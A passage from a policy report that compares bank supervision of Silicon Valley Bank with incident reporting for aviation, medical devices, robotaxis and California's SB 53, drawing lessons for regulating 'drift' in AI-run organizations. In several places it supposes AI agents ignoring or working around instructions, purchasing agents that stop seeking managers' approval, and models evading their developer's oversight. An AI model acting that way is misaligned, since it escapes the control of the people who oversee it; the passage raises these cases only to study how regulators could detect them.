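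SVB then had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Six concerned liquidity, one concerned interest-rate modeling, and nearly half concerned technology, data or outside vendors. The Ritz Herald's *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons* reports that in October 2026 the Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman claimed none of the 54 findings issued since 2019 addressed the bank's core financial risks. Her claim is overstated, given the seven findings on liquidity and interest rates. It would be closer to correct if she meant that the findings criticized the bank's methods but did not require it to reduce its losses or raise money.

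### What an outsider could calculate

Accounting rules let a bank report bonds at roughly their original cost if it intends to hold them until they are repaid. A fall in the market price of these held-to-maturity bonds does not reduce the bank's reported equity, which is the value of its assets minus its debts. But the bank must disclose their market value, so anyone can subtract it from the reported cost to get the unrealized loss, which is what the bank would lose if it sold them.

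At the end of 2022, according to the Federal Reserve OIG, this loss was about $15.2 billion, up from $1.3 billion a year earlier. The bank's equity was $15.5 billion. The comparison is therefore:

- unrealized loss as a share of equity: 15.2 ÷ 15.5 = 98%
- equity left after the loss: 15.5 − 15.2 = $0.3 billion

SVB's reported equity already reflected another $2.5 billion of unrealized losses on bonds it was prepared to sell, so adding them would count them twice. A tax deduction would have improved the result somewhat if the bank had made enough profit to use it. Even so, the margin was tiny for a bank with $209 billion in assets.

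A further rise in interest rates of about a twentieth of a percentage point would have used up the remaining $0.3 billion. SVB's annual report gave the average duration of these bonds as 6.2 years, which means that a rise of one percentage point in market rates would reduce their value by roughly 6.2%, or $5.6 billion on about $91 billion of bonds.

The unrealized loss mattered less if the bank never had to sell its bonds, because the borrowers would almost certainly repay them in full. Whether it would have to sell depended on whether depositors stayed. About 94% of SVB's deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit, compared with 41% at other large banks. A reader could see from these two public figures, the unrealized loss and the uninsured share, that withdrawals might force the bank to sell bonds at a loss it could not absorb.

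The annual report came out only two weeks before the failure, but readers could have made similar calculations from quarterly filings during 2022. Those who relied on the usual summary measure, SVB's main regulatory capital ratio, would have been reassured. It was 12%, better than the 10% average for its peers, because it left out the unrealized losses on both kinds of bonds.

The public learned much less than supervisors did about how the bank was run. Banking Dive found the chief risk officer's April 2022 departure in the 2023 proxy statement, which is sent to shareholders before their annual meeting. The statement also showed that the board's risk committee had more than doubled its meetings to 18. Both facts might have worried a careful reader, but by then supervisors had known about the departure for roughly a year.

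### Who noticed, and what they did

By June 2022, a Federal Reserve surveillance team had identified SVB's holding company as one of the institutions with the highest unrealized losses. The team warned that a large withdrawal of deposits could force such banks to sell at a loss, and it put the company on a watch list. Two months later, the examiners responsible for SVB wrote that its large holdings of cash and bonds reduced its risk. They were considering whether borrowers would repay, not the surveillance team's concern about what the bonds would sell for. The OIG concluded that the examiners should have acted on the warnings.

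Supervisors' allocation of time in earlier years had drawn attention away from SVB's liquidity. A scoring model recommended that examiners spend 50 hours on the bank's liquidity in 2019 and 3,920 hours on its loans. Officials told the OIG that the model was designed for community banks, which have less than $10 billion in assets.

Some investors noticed SVB's problems at about the same time as the surveillance team or slightly earlier. Short selling began to rise in April 2022, roughly when the bank's losses became substantial. But short sellers could not make the bank raise capital, and many professionals were unconcerned. On March 1, 2023, twelve stock analysts rated the shares a "buy", eleven a "hold" and one a "sell". Credit rating agencies had kept their ratings stable since 2015.

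Examiners and investors also influenced each other. In October 2022, examiners proposed leaving SVB's rating for interest-rate risk unchanged. By their November meeting, the bank had told them its income was falling, and its shares had dropped after the earnings call. The examiners noted both facts in their meeting documents and proposed a downgrade. They planned to issue it in the first quarter of 2023, but the bank failed first. As late as January, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, officials thought the liquidity rating might go either up or down.

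Most depositors did nothing until March 8. That day SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion from investors. Another bank, Silvergate, announced the same day that it was closing. On March 9 customers withdrew about $42 billion, a quarter of SVB's $166 billion in deposits, and asked for another $100 billion for the next day. Together, these requests came to about 86% of deposits. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days before it failed in 2008.

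SVB did not test its ability to borrow from the Federal Reserve's emergency lending facility in 2022, and it could not move its bonds there quickly enough to use them as collateral. The Federal Reserve thinks better preparation probably would not have saved the bank but could have made its failure more orderly. The FDIC later estimated that the failure cost the deposit insurance fund about $16.1 billion.

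### Whether secrecy caused the delay

One reading of this history is that examiners found the problem but failed to act, and that secrecy shielded them from pressure that would have made them do so. The official reviews strongly support the claim of inaction. In 2023 the Federal Reserve blamed a slow, consensus-based process, unclear authority, and a culture in which staff felt they needed more evidence than before. It linked that culture to a change in policy after 2018, though it found no formal order for the change. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the OIG did not adopt this explanation.

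The Federal Reserve returned to the question in 2026 and hired Starling Advisory Group to conduct an outside review. Bowman announced the preliminary findings in September (NBC Palm Springs, *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse*, 2026). Starling concluded that supervisors knew or should have known about the bank's main vulnerabilities by March 2022. It blamed unclear authority and a "culture of risk aversion", in which some staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain. It did not blame the 2018 regulatory changes or any directive from Randal Quarles, the vice chair for supervision until October 2021.

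Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the review appeared to "rewrite history". She had earlier called for an investigation into the choice of Starling, citing its connections to Quarles. The Federal Reserve did not publish the full report with the announcement, so outsiders could not check the disputed part. The two reviews do agree on the delay, and the absence of a directive is consistent with the earlier finding that staff sensed a change without one.

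Neither explanation treats secrecy as the main cause, but secrecy probably made the problem worse. In *Artificial Intelligence and Improving Bank Supervision*, Amit Seru argues that supervisors have an incentive to wait. Politicians and bankers criticize supervisors who act and turn out to be wrong, whereas a problem left alone may go away, or emerge so late that nobody can assign responsibility. Secrecy strengthens that incentive. Seru suggests using AI to flag serious deterioration and then requiring supervisors to explain why they are not acting.

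Sharing information with more people inside the Federal Reserve did not solve the problem. Senior staff received a memo in December 2022 reporting that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year, and the Board of Governors was briefed on February 14, 2023. Board staff also reviewed the San Francisco team's performance in 2022, rated its large-bank supervision "strong" and credited the SVB team with "superior ability". These officials had confidential information and some authority to act on it, but the bank still had no enforcement agreement when it failed.

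It is also unclear whether publishing the August 2022 downgrade would have helped. It might have forced SVB to raise capital seven months sooner, while investors were still fairly confident, or it might have caused uninsured depositors to run that much sooner.

Some remedies would put pressure on supervisors without public disclosure. In April 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that regulators add triggers for action that are not based on capital, as JD Supra reported. The Federal Reserve has begun requiring monthly reports that let examiners take unresolved concerns directly to senior supervisors. An AI regulator could use either approach, though the monthly reports would work only if senior officials responded to them.

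### Whether the public had enough information

The other reading is that the public had enough information, reacted late and then did great damage. This is fair for the bonds and deposits. Regulators had even expected large depositors to watch for such risks. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, deposit insurance leaves out very large accounts partly because their owners are thought able to judge a bank's health.

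Outsiders had good information about SVB's financial position but poor information about whether anyone was controlling it. They did not know that the bank was failing its own liquidity test and changing the assumptions, or that examiners considered its board and risk management ineffective. These problems helped make the bank's position so dangerous, and they are also the facts that most resemble drift.

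Once depositors did react, their only effective response was to withdraw their money, and together they destroyed the bank. The 2023 review suggested that social media had fueled the run. Consultants working on the 2026 review found no evidence that social media triggered or accelerated it, and The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* reported that 96% of the social media discussion appeared after failure had become inevitable. Venture capital firms and the companies they funded could still have coordinated by phone or private message.

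After the failure, the Federal Reserve published examination reports, rating letters, the December memo and the February briefing. These records let outsiders judge the supervisors for the first time, but they came far too late to help anyone detect the problem. Bowman complained in October 2023 that an outside reviewer still lacked the full record and could not interview staff extensively, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed's Bowman seeks third-party review of bank failure response* (2023).

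### What applies to drift

SVB tended to change its assumptions when it exceeded a limit, and an AI-run organization could similarly change what counts as an unreviewed decision and report an improvement. A regulator would need to see each change in method and recalculate the old figures, and a public report should at least disclose that the method changed.

Good results can also hide weak control. Examiners repeatedly treated SVB's strong profits as a reason to worry less about its management. An AI regulator might make the same mistake if AI agents were ignoring instructions but finishing projects early. Examiners made the governance findings in May 2022, more than nine months before the bank failed. This is some evidence against the new bank supervision standards that would give such weaknesses less weight until they threaten a bank's finances.

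Supervision hours for SVB fell by more than 40% from 2017 to 2020 while the bank grew rapidly. A new supervisory team then needed time to learn about the bank and hesitated to overturn the bank's old rating. An AI company could change even faster, so a regulator might need to expand its team before the company crosses a threshold.

AI companies do not face the danger of a run, so it is easier to publish some kinds of supervisory information about them. For instance, a regulator could publish the number of unresolved findings at each company and how long they had been open, while keeping the details confidential. SVB's 31 findings would have been an imperfect signal, since most had little to do with why it failed, but a comparison with its peers would have correctly suggested that SVB was in worse shape.

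The simple comparison of losses with equity does not carry over either. Banks have standard accounts and are insolvent once their losses exceed their equity, but nobody has defined a similar point at which humans have lost control of an organization. SVB's collapse also forced the Federal Reserve to explain what it had known. Drift may never cause such an obvious failure, so a regulator that missed it might never have to disclose its records.

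## Incident reports in aviation, medical devices and automated vehicles

Bank examiners look for problems themselves, but regulators in many other industries depend mainly on incident reports from companies or their employees. California's frontier AI law takes this approach to critical safety incidents. Three US programs differ in who files incident reports and who can read them.

| Program | Who reports | Is it mandatory? | What the public can read |
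|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System, since 1976 | Individual pilots, controllers, mechanics and others | No | Selected reports with identities removed |
| FDA alternative summary reports, 1997 to 2019 | Medical device manufacturers | Yes, in a shortened form | Almost nothing until 2019 |
| Standing General Order on automated driving, since 2021 | Vehicle manufacturers and operators | Yes | Most of each report, but companies can withhold three fields |

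### How NASA handles aviation reports

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew came dangerously close to a mountain while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington. The pilots told their company, but there was no mechanism for sharing the warning with other airlines (NASA, 2021). That December, TWA Flight 514 hit the mountain on the same approach, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting program the following May. But the FAA also fines pilots and suspends their licenses. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA recognized that this role would discourage people from trusting the program. The FAA asked NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to act as a third party. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in April 1976, with FAA funding.

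NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out how it handles a report:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic, flight attendant or other aviation worker files a report online or by post.
2. Two analysts screen it within five working days. If it describes a hazard that needs attention, they can send an alert, without identifying details, to an organization with the authority to fix it.
3. The analysts combine reports of the same event and choose which ones to study in detail. For the rest, NASA keeps only broad categories.
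4. An analyst may phone the reporter to clarify something.
5. NASA removes all identifying details. It returns the strip of the form with the reporter's name on it, which serves as proof of filing.
6. NASA adds the finished report to a public online database and destroys the original.

A pilot who files a report also gets some protection from penalties. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if four conditions are met. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot was unqualified. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The pilot must prove that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

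The FAA may not ask NASA for information that would identify anyone involved, and NASA may not provide it. But this protection does not cover the most serious events. According to the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, an older version of the rules, NASA refers reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board without removing identities.

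The program received about 400 reports a month when it started and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year, the total had reached 2,068,784. Confidentiality probably helped a great deal, since few pilots would volunteer their mistakes to an agency that could use them as evidence. But its effect is hard to separate from the effect of waiving penalties. Online filing has also made reporting easier, and there are far more flights than in 1976.

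### Why the reports do not give accident rates

Because people choose whether to file, the number of reports depends on their willingness to report as well as on how often things go wrong. Suppose two airports have the same number of flights. Pilots have 100 close calls at the first and report half of them, while pilots at the second have 200 and report a fifth. The first airport gets 50 reports and the second gets 40, so the safer airport looks more dangerous.

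Trends can mislead in the same way. If close calls at the second airport fell from 200 to 150 while the share reported rose from 20% to 40%, the number of reports would rise from 40 to 60. Likewise, a company that encouraged its staff to report odd behavior by AI agents could appear to be getting worse because it was paying closer attention.

The incentives also affect which events people report. A pilot who suspects that a controller noticed a mistake has more reason to seek protection than one who is sure that nobody did. The number of reports also depends on the amount of flying. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a drop of 39%, but the pandemic had grounded much of the fleet, so the drop can't be read as a 39% improvement in safety.

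*Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an aviation safety reference article, warns that people commonly treat the reports as a statistically valid dataset, which they are not. They are much better as evidence that a particular thing can go wrong, and how.

### Who finds patterns in the aviation reports

NASA's analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and they look for patterns before the public sees anything. By the end of 2023 they had sent 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 278 reports. Many concerned ordinary faults with quick fixes. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles International Airport agreed to enlarge a painted X on the pavement and move it closer to the runway edge, so that pilots would not mistake the area for an active taxiway. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts had conflicting information about a holding pattern and said it would correct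 them. NASA has no authority to correct a problem and relies on others to cooperate.

Outsiders also query the public database more than 2,100 times a month. Between 2014 and 2023, NASA staff ran 58 special searches for the FAA, 43 for airlines and 12 for the media, including one for CBS News on hazardous materials. So confidentiality for reporters has not prevented the public from learning about hazards.

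Removing identities from incident reports prevents readers from learning which organization has a problem. If twenty crews misread the same chart, a reader can see that the chart is confusing, but the public reports may not reveal that all twenty crews work for an airline whose training is getting worse. Investigators cannot go back to the original reports because NASA has destroyed them.

The ASRS is a better model for sharing warnings among AI developers than for detecting drift at any one company. An engineer who saw agents work around an instruction could report it without fear, and other companies could check whether their own agents did the same. But the system relies on human witnesses, and an AI-run organization would have fewer as its agents took over more work.

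### The FDA's hidden device reports

Medical device manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, and about certain malfunctions. The FDA publishes most of these reports in its Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. It now receives more than two million reports a year, according to FDA's *MDR Data Files*. Doctors and engineers search MAUDE for signs that a device is dangerous.

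From 1997 to 2019 the FDA also accepted "alternative summary reports", which did not appear in MAUDE. KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* brought the program to wide attention in March 2019. Larry Kessler, a former FDA official who helped start the program, told the outlet that about 15 staff had thousands of reports to review each month, and that many were so similar that reading them individually was "mind-numbing". The FDA therefore let some manufacturers send a periodic spreadsheet instead, which reviewers could scan for new problems or a sudden increase in old ones.

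Jeff Shuren, then head of the FDA's device center, said there were 108 of these exemptions (Shuren, in *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, 2019). They covered events the agency considered well known and generally did not cover deaths. Shuren argued that summaries let reviewers concentrate on newer and less understood risks. Summary reporting is a reasonable way to use a small staff, and an AI regulator might need something like it if AI agents generated thousands of minor incidents a month.

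But the case for summaries does not explain why the FDA kept them from the public. The agency says the files were not in a format compatible with MAUDE. That is a weak reason for withholding them for two decades, since the FDA posted them as ordinary data files about three months after the investigation appeared. Neither trade secrets nor a fear of discouraging candor seems to have been the main reason.

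Few people outside the agency knew about the files. Robert Califf, who led the FDA from 2016 to 2017, told KFF Health News that he had never heard of the program. The device experts at ECRI, a nonprofit that studies medical safety, had not heard of it either. The FDA published a list of the exempted devices when the program began but later stopped publishing it, and Kessler said he did not know why.

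### What the stapler figures looked like from outside

Surgical staplers cut and seal tissue at the same time. If one fails on a large blood vessel, the patient can bleed to death in minutes. But anyone who searched MAUDE for stapler problems found very few. KFF Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database* later reported the totals the FDA gave its advisers.

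| Period and products | Public reports | Hidden reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, staplers | 84 | Nearly 10,000 |
| 2011 to 2018, staplers and staples | About 54,000 | About 56,000 |

The two rows look inconsistent because the longer period includes reports about staples as well as staplers. Experts told KFF Health News that these were different names for the same problem. A surgeon who searched the public file only for staplers would have missed nearly all of the reports, while one who also searched for staples would have found about half. Both the secret file and poor labels in the public file therefore contributed to the confusion.

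According to ECRI's *4 Ways to Prevent Harm from Surgical Staplers*, the 109,997 reports from both files included 412 deaths, 11,181 serious injuries and 98,404 malfunctions. The FDA warns that device reports cannot give a failure rate, because many events go unreported, the reported cause may be unverified, and the agency does not know how often people use each device.

The missing reports nevertheless affected how doctors judged the risk. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, saw a stapler lock up while he was helping to remove an appendix. He searched the FDA's public database and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. A former device company manager told KFF Health News that sales representatives could print only the public reports, which made a product look safer than it did in the FDA's full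 records.

### Who noticed the stapler problem

Several people noticed parts of the problem years before the FDA changed its rules. S. Lori Brown, an FDA official with access to the hidden file, published an article in 2004 that counted more than 5,100 reports in the file's first 28 months. She also called the 112 stapler-related deaths reported publicly from 1994 to 2001 a "reason for concern". ECRI, which did not know about the hidden program, put staplers on its list of the top ten health technology hazards in 2010 and 2017. Kwazneski published his survey in 2013.

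The regulator had the fullest information and at least one employee who recognized a problem, but it was slow to act. This resembles the Federal Reserve's experience with Silicon Valley Bank. The outsiders recognized the hazard from experience in operating rooms.

KFF Health News discovered the secret program by following passing references in public records, filing requests under the Freedom of Information Act and questioning the FDA for months. Its reporters had no complete file to analyze, and they succeeded partly because the agency had left a few public traces of the program.

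The investigation appears to have sped up the FDA's response, though some changes were already under way. The agency had revoked many exemptions in 2017, and staplers lost access to the hidden system in February 2019. The other steps followed quickly:

- On March 8, 2019, the FDA warned doctors about an increasing number of problems in FDA's *Safe Use of Surgical Staplers and Staples* (2019).
- In April it proposed moving staplers for internal use out of its lowest-risk class, which also contains tongue depressors.
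- In May an advisory panel reviewed the risks and unanimously supported the move.
- In June the FDA ended the summary program, revoked the last exemptions and published the old files.
- In October 2021 it issued the final order, which requires manufacturers to submit these staplers for review before selling them.

The FDA's final order *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* (2021) describes a legal limit on the scientific evidence the agency can use to reclassify a device. The evidence must be publicly available, which excludes trade secrets and confidential commercial information. If an AI law contained a similar rule, a regulator could collect strong confidential evidence and still be unable to base a formal decision on it.

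### Whether secrecy produced more reports

Manufacturers already had to report these events, so the hidden program was not needed to persuade them to do so. Summaries may have made reporting less work. The number of events reported to the hidden file rose from 431,000 in 2014 to 481,000 in 2017, but these figures do not show how many the companies would have reported under the ordinary rules.

Medtronic, which owns Covidien, the stapler maker that used the exemption, does not seem to have stopped reporting once the public could see its reports. It publicly reported 1,000 staple problems in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after the exemption ended. Nearly 10,000 stapler reports were hidden in 2016, which suggests that much of the increase came from reports that would previously have been hidden. The comparison is rough because the categories and years do not match exactly and the annual count of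 hidden reports fluctuated.

### What the released files contained

KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* counted 5.7 million incidents in the files the FDA released. The FDA puts the total at more than six million records, but some of those are updates to earlier reports. Blood glucose meters accounted for 2.4 million incidents and dental implants for 2.1 million. The FDA replied that large numbers were to be expected because so many people use these products.

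The files also let outsiders check whether the FDA had enforced its own rules. KFF Health News found 176 deaths in them. About two-thirds involved certain heart valves, the only deaths eligible for the program. Of the 59 ineligible deaths, only eight appeared to have been revised in later summaries. The FDA said it usually questioned manufacturers about such reports, and that the ineligible deaths made up only 0.001% of the total. That percentage shows that they were rare, but not what happened to the other 51. The FDA also said it had made companies refile some deaths in MAUDE, where a search of the summaries would not find them.

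The published reports were also incomplete at first, because the FDA left out the codes that described what had happened to patients. Without those codes, Madris Tomes, a former FDA manager who runs a website for searching device data, could not tell whether the breast implant reports included cases of cancer. The FDA added the codes in February 2022.

Patients have since used the records in court. KFF Health News described a lawsuit in which a patient alleged that Covidien's failure to report malfunctions publicly had hidden the true risks of its staplers. Covidien denied her claims and said the FDA had invited it in 2001 to file summaries instead. If so, a company could follow a regulator's instructions and still leave the public misinformed about a device's risks.

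The FDA still accepts summaries of some malfunctions, but they now go into MAUDE. More than 5,600 types of device are eligible. A summary of 156 incidents appears as one report with a note of the number, so a reader who only counts reports will undercount incidents. The FDA does not allow deaths or serious injuries in these summaries and can demand individual reports when it needs them. Putting the summaries in MAUDE is a clear improvement, but an AI regulator that published summaries should record the number of incidents in a field that anyone can total.

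### Crash reports for automated vehicles

In 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, began requiring companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Its current order, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers automated driving systems, which drive without human supervision under certain conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which controls steering and speed while a human watches the road.

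A company must report a serious crash to NHTSA within five days of learning of it if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. A crash is serious if, for example, it killed someone or sent someone to a hospital. Companies report less serious crashes involving automated driving systems once a month.

The form asks for details such as the place, the vehicle's speed, what it hit and whether anyone was hurt. It also asks for a narrative, a written description of what happened. NHTSA updates the public data monthly, with personal information removed. According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026), companies can claim confidentiality for three fields:

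- the version of the automation software
- whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, the conditions in which its developer intends the system to drive
- the narrative

A company can mark parts of the narrative as confidential business information, and NHTSA removes them from the public version. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*, which summarizes a 2026 notice from the agency, notes that NHTSA will review these claims for possible later release. NHTSA therefore withholds the material before any check of whether the claim is justified.

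### What a redacted entry leaves out

The following crash is invented, but the withheld fields are the three that companies can claim.

| Field | Full entry | Redacted entry |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Austin, Texas | Austin, Texas |
| Speed before crash | 9 mph | 9 mph |
| Crash with | Cyclist | Cyclist |
| Injury | Minor | Minor |
| Software version | 7.2 | Withheld |
| Within design domain | Yes | Withheld |
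| Narrative | The vehicle stopped for a delivery van. A remote operator told it to go around. It entered the bicycle lane and hit a cyclist coming from behind. | Withheld |

The redacted entry shows that a slow-moving vehicle hit a cyclist. The full entry also shows that a human operator approved the maneuver and that neither the vehicle nor the operator reacted to the cyclist in time. Several such crashes would look unrelated with all three fields withheld. If the full entries described the same sequence, a reader could suspect a fault in how operators and vehicles work together, and if most of them involved version 7.2, the reader could ask whether a recent update had caused it.

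Redaction can also affect simple counts. NHTSA leaves a crash out of its charts if the company listed the automation system in use as "Unknown, see Narrative". If the company has also withheld the narrative, the public cannot check it to identify the system. NHTSA warns that its charts may also count some crashes twice, because more than one company can report the same event and there may be too little information to match the reports.

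Tesla, the best-known company to withhold narratives, did so for years in its reports on driver-assistance crashes, and again in 2025 for crashes involving its robotaxi service in Austin. Waymo and Zoox, which also operate driverless taxis, let NHTSA publish most of their narratives. In 2024 the journalist Timothy B. Lee used Waymo's narratives to examine its most serious crashes, and found that in most of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. Outsiders could not do a similar analysis of Tesla's crashes from the public data.

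Waymo's practice suggests that a company can write a useful crash narrative without revealing valuable technology. Waymo also had a commercial reason to publish, because it attributed fault to other drivers in many of its narratives. A company whose vehicles caused more of their own crashes would have more to lose by publishing, whether or not the narratives contained any secrets. If companies can choose what to withhold, the public file will probably be least informative about the companies that most need attention.

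### Whether redaction helps the regulator

NHTSA receives the full narrative even when the public does not, and it has used crash reports to find patterns. In May 2024 it opened an investigation of Waymo based on 22 reports of crashes or possible traffic violations, including collisions with gates and chains. Waymo later updated its software and in 2025 recalled about 1,200 vehicles over such collisions. NHTSA also had videos and other information, so the outcome can't be attributed to the reporting program alone.

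There is little evidence that confidentiality increased the number of reports. Filing is mandatory, and companies that publish their narratives file too. Tesla withheld its narratives and still submitted some reports months after the crashes, which led NHTSA to open an audit of the company in August 2025. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

Confidentiality might still make the narratives more candid, as the OCC argues it does for bank examinations. Only NHTSA can compare the withheld narratives with the published ones to test this. The agency could publish its findings without releasing the narratives.

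### The 2025 amendment and the renewal in 2026

NHTSA issued the current version of the order on April 24, 2025, and it took effect on June 16. The law firm Sidley wrote in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* that it keeps the basic structure but significantly eases some of the duties. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and they no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle needed towing.

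Peter Simshauser, NHTSA's chief counsel, said the changes would let manufacturers "develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process", as FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) reported. NHTSA later estimated that the time companies spend on the reports would fall by about 39%, from 31,319 to 19,208 hours a year. The extra days to report may produce better first reports, because companies often know little about a crash on the first day. Dropping minor crashes removes some noise but could also hide a pattern across many of them.

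NHTSA also changed how its charts classify crashes, from whether the vehicle had an automated driving system to which system was in use before the crash. The new measure is probably better, but a reader comparing charts from before and after June 2025 could mistake the change in method for a change in safety. NHTSA discloses the change next to the charts.

In May 2026 NHTSA published a notice renewing the program under the 2025 rules, which appear to remain in force in October 2026. Consumer Reports filed comments supporting the renewal but objected that companies could still redact potentially critical details. It argued that narratives help researchers and the public understand how a crash occurred. *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cites a January 2026 Consumer Reports survey in which 89% of Americans said companies should have to report dangerous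 incidents involving self-driving vehicles to regulators. The survey question was about reporting to regulators, so the result does not show how many people want the narratives published.

### When Cruise left out part of a crash

A regulator's fuller access is of limited use if the company leaves important information out of its report. Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, did this in October 2023.

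On the night of October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise employees met with NHTSA and California officials the next day. They played video of the crash but did not point out the dragging, and poor internet connections interrupted the video in some meetings. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees had already known about the dragging. Cruise then omitted it from written crash reports to NHTSA. It also showed journalists a clip that ended before the dragging began.

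California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned about the dragging from another government agency and then obtained the full video from Cruise, but Cruise said it had shown the department the full video at their first meeting. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the company had relied on the video to show what had happened and had failed to make sure that officials saw and understood the important part. It blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, among other things, but did not find that employees had set out to deceive them.

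The consequences came from several authorities:

- The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless vehicles on October 24, 2023.
- The California Public Utilities Commission imposed a penalty of $112,500 in 2024.
- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024, and required Cruise to submit a plan for improving its compliance and to report more often.
- In November 2024 Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine as part of a deal to defer prosecution.

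The confidentiality provisions did not make Cruise candid. It could have told NHTSA about the dragging and claimed confidentiality for the narrative, but its reports left the dragging out, so publishing them in full would not have revealed it either. Officials needed the video, which the public had no power to demand. An AI regulator that received only a company's written summary of an incident would have the same problem, so it would need the right to see the underlying logs.

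The three financial penalties came to about $2.1 million, which was small for a company on which General Motors had spent billions. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more because it stopped the company's driverless service in California. Cruise soon suspended driverless operations nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

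## California's frontier AI law: what the state sees and what the public sees

Like the robotaxi rules, California's law on advanced AI depends on companies to describe their own problems accurately. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law requires companies to publish some documents and send others confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response.

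The law applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Computing used for later fine-tuning counts toward that total. Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue (including that of affiliated companies) exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Nearly all of these duties concern catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following in that incident:

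- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

An AI-run organization could drift far from how it was meant to operate without approaching these thresholds. For example, the purchasing agents described earlier gradually stopped asking managers for approval, but they would pose no catastrophic risk in this sense unless their purchases could foreseeably lead to harm on that scale.

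### What companies must publish

A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the risk from internal use, such as the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also cover how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The developer must follow its framework and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

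The law does not specify how demanding a framework must be. A September 2025 committee analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures. Companies can be penalized for breaking their own frameworks, so they have a reason to promise little in them.

Anthropic may be an example. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher writes that the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect. She calls it much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary safety policy because it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Gallagher works for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises, so criticizing them is part of her job. She also reports the opposing view of policy analyst Dean Ball that the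 law's flexibility is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for officials to define best practices.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved.

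SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer makes a model available for others to use. A company could run most of its research with an unreleased model and never publish a report on it. This is a serious gap for detecting drift, since a developer may use its most capable model for much of its own work long before anyone outside can use it.

### What companies report in confidence

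A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law requires the state's reporting form to include four things:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
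- a "short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

The fourth field is useful because it separates problems inside a company from problems among its customers. But the law does not require companies to name the model, provide system logs, or explain which safeguards failed. Cruise left the dragging out of its crash reports, which shows how much a company can omit from a short written account.

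Large frontier developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing.

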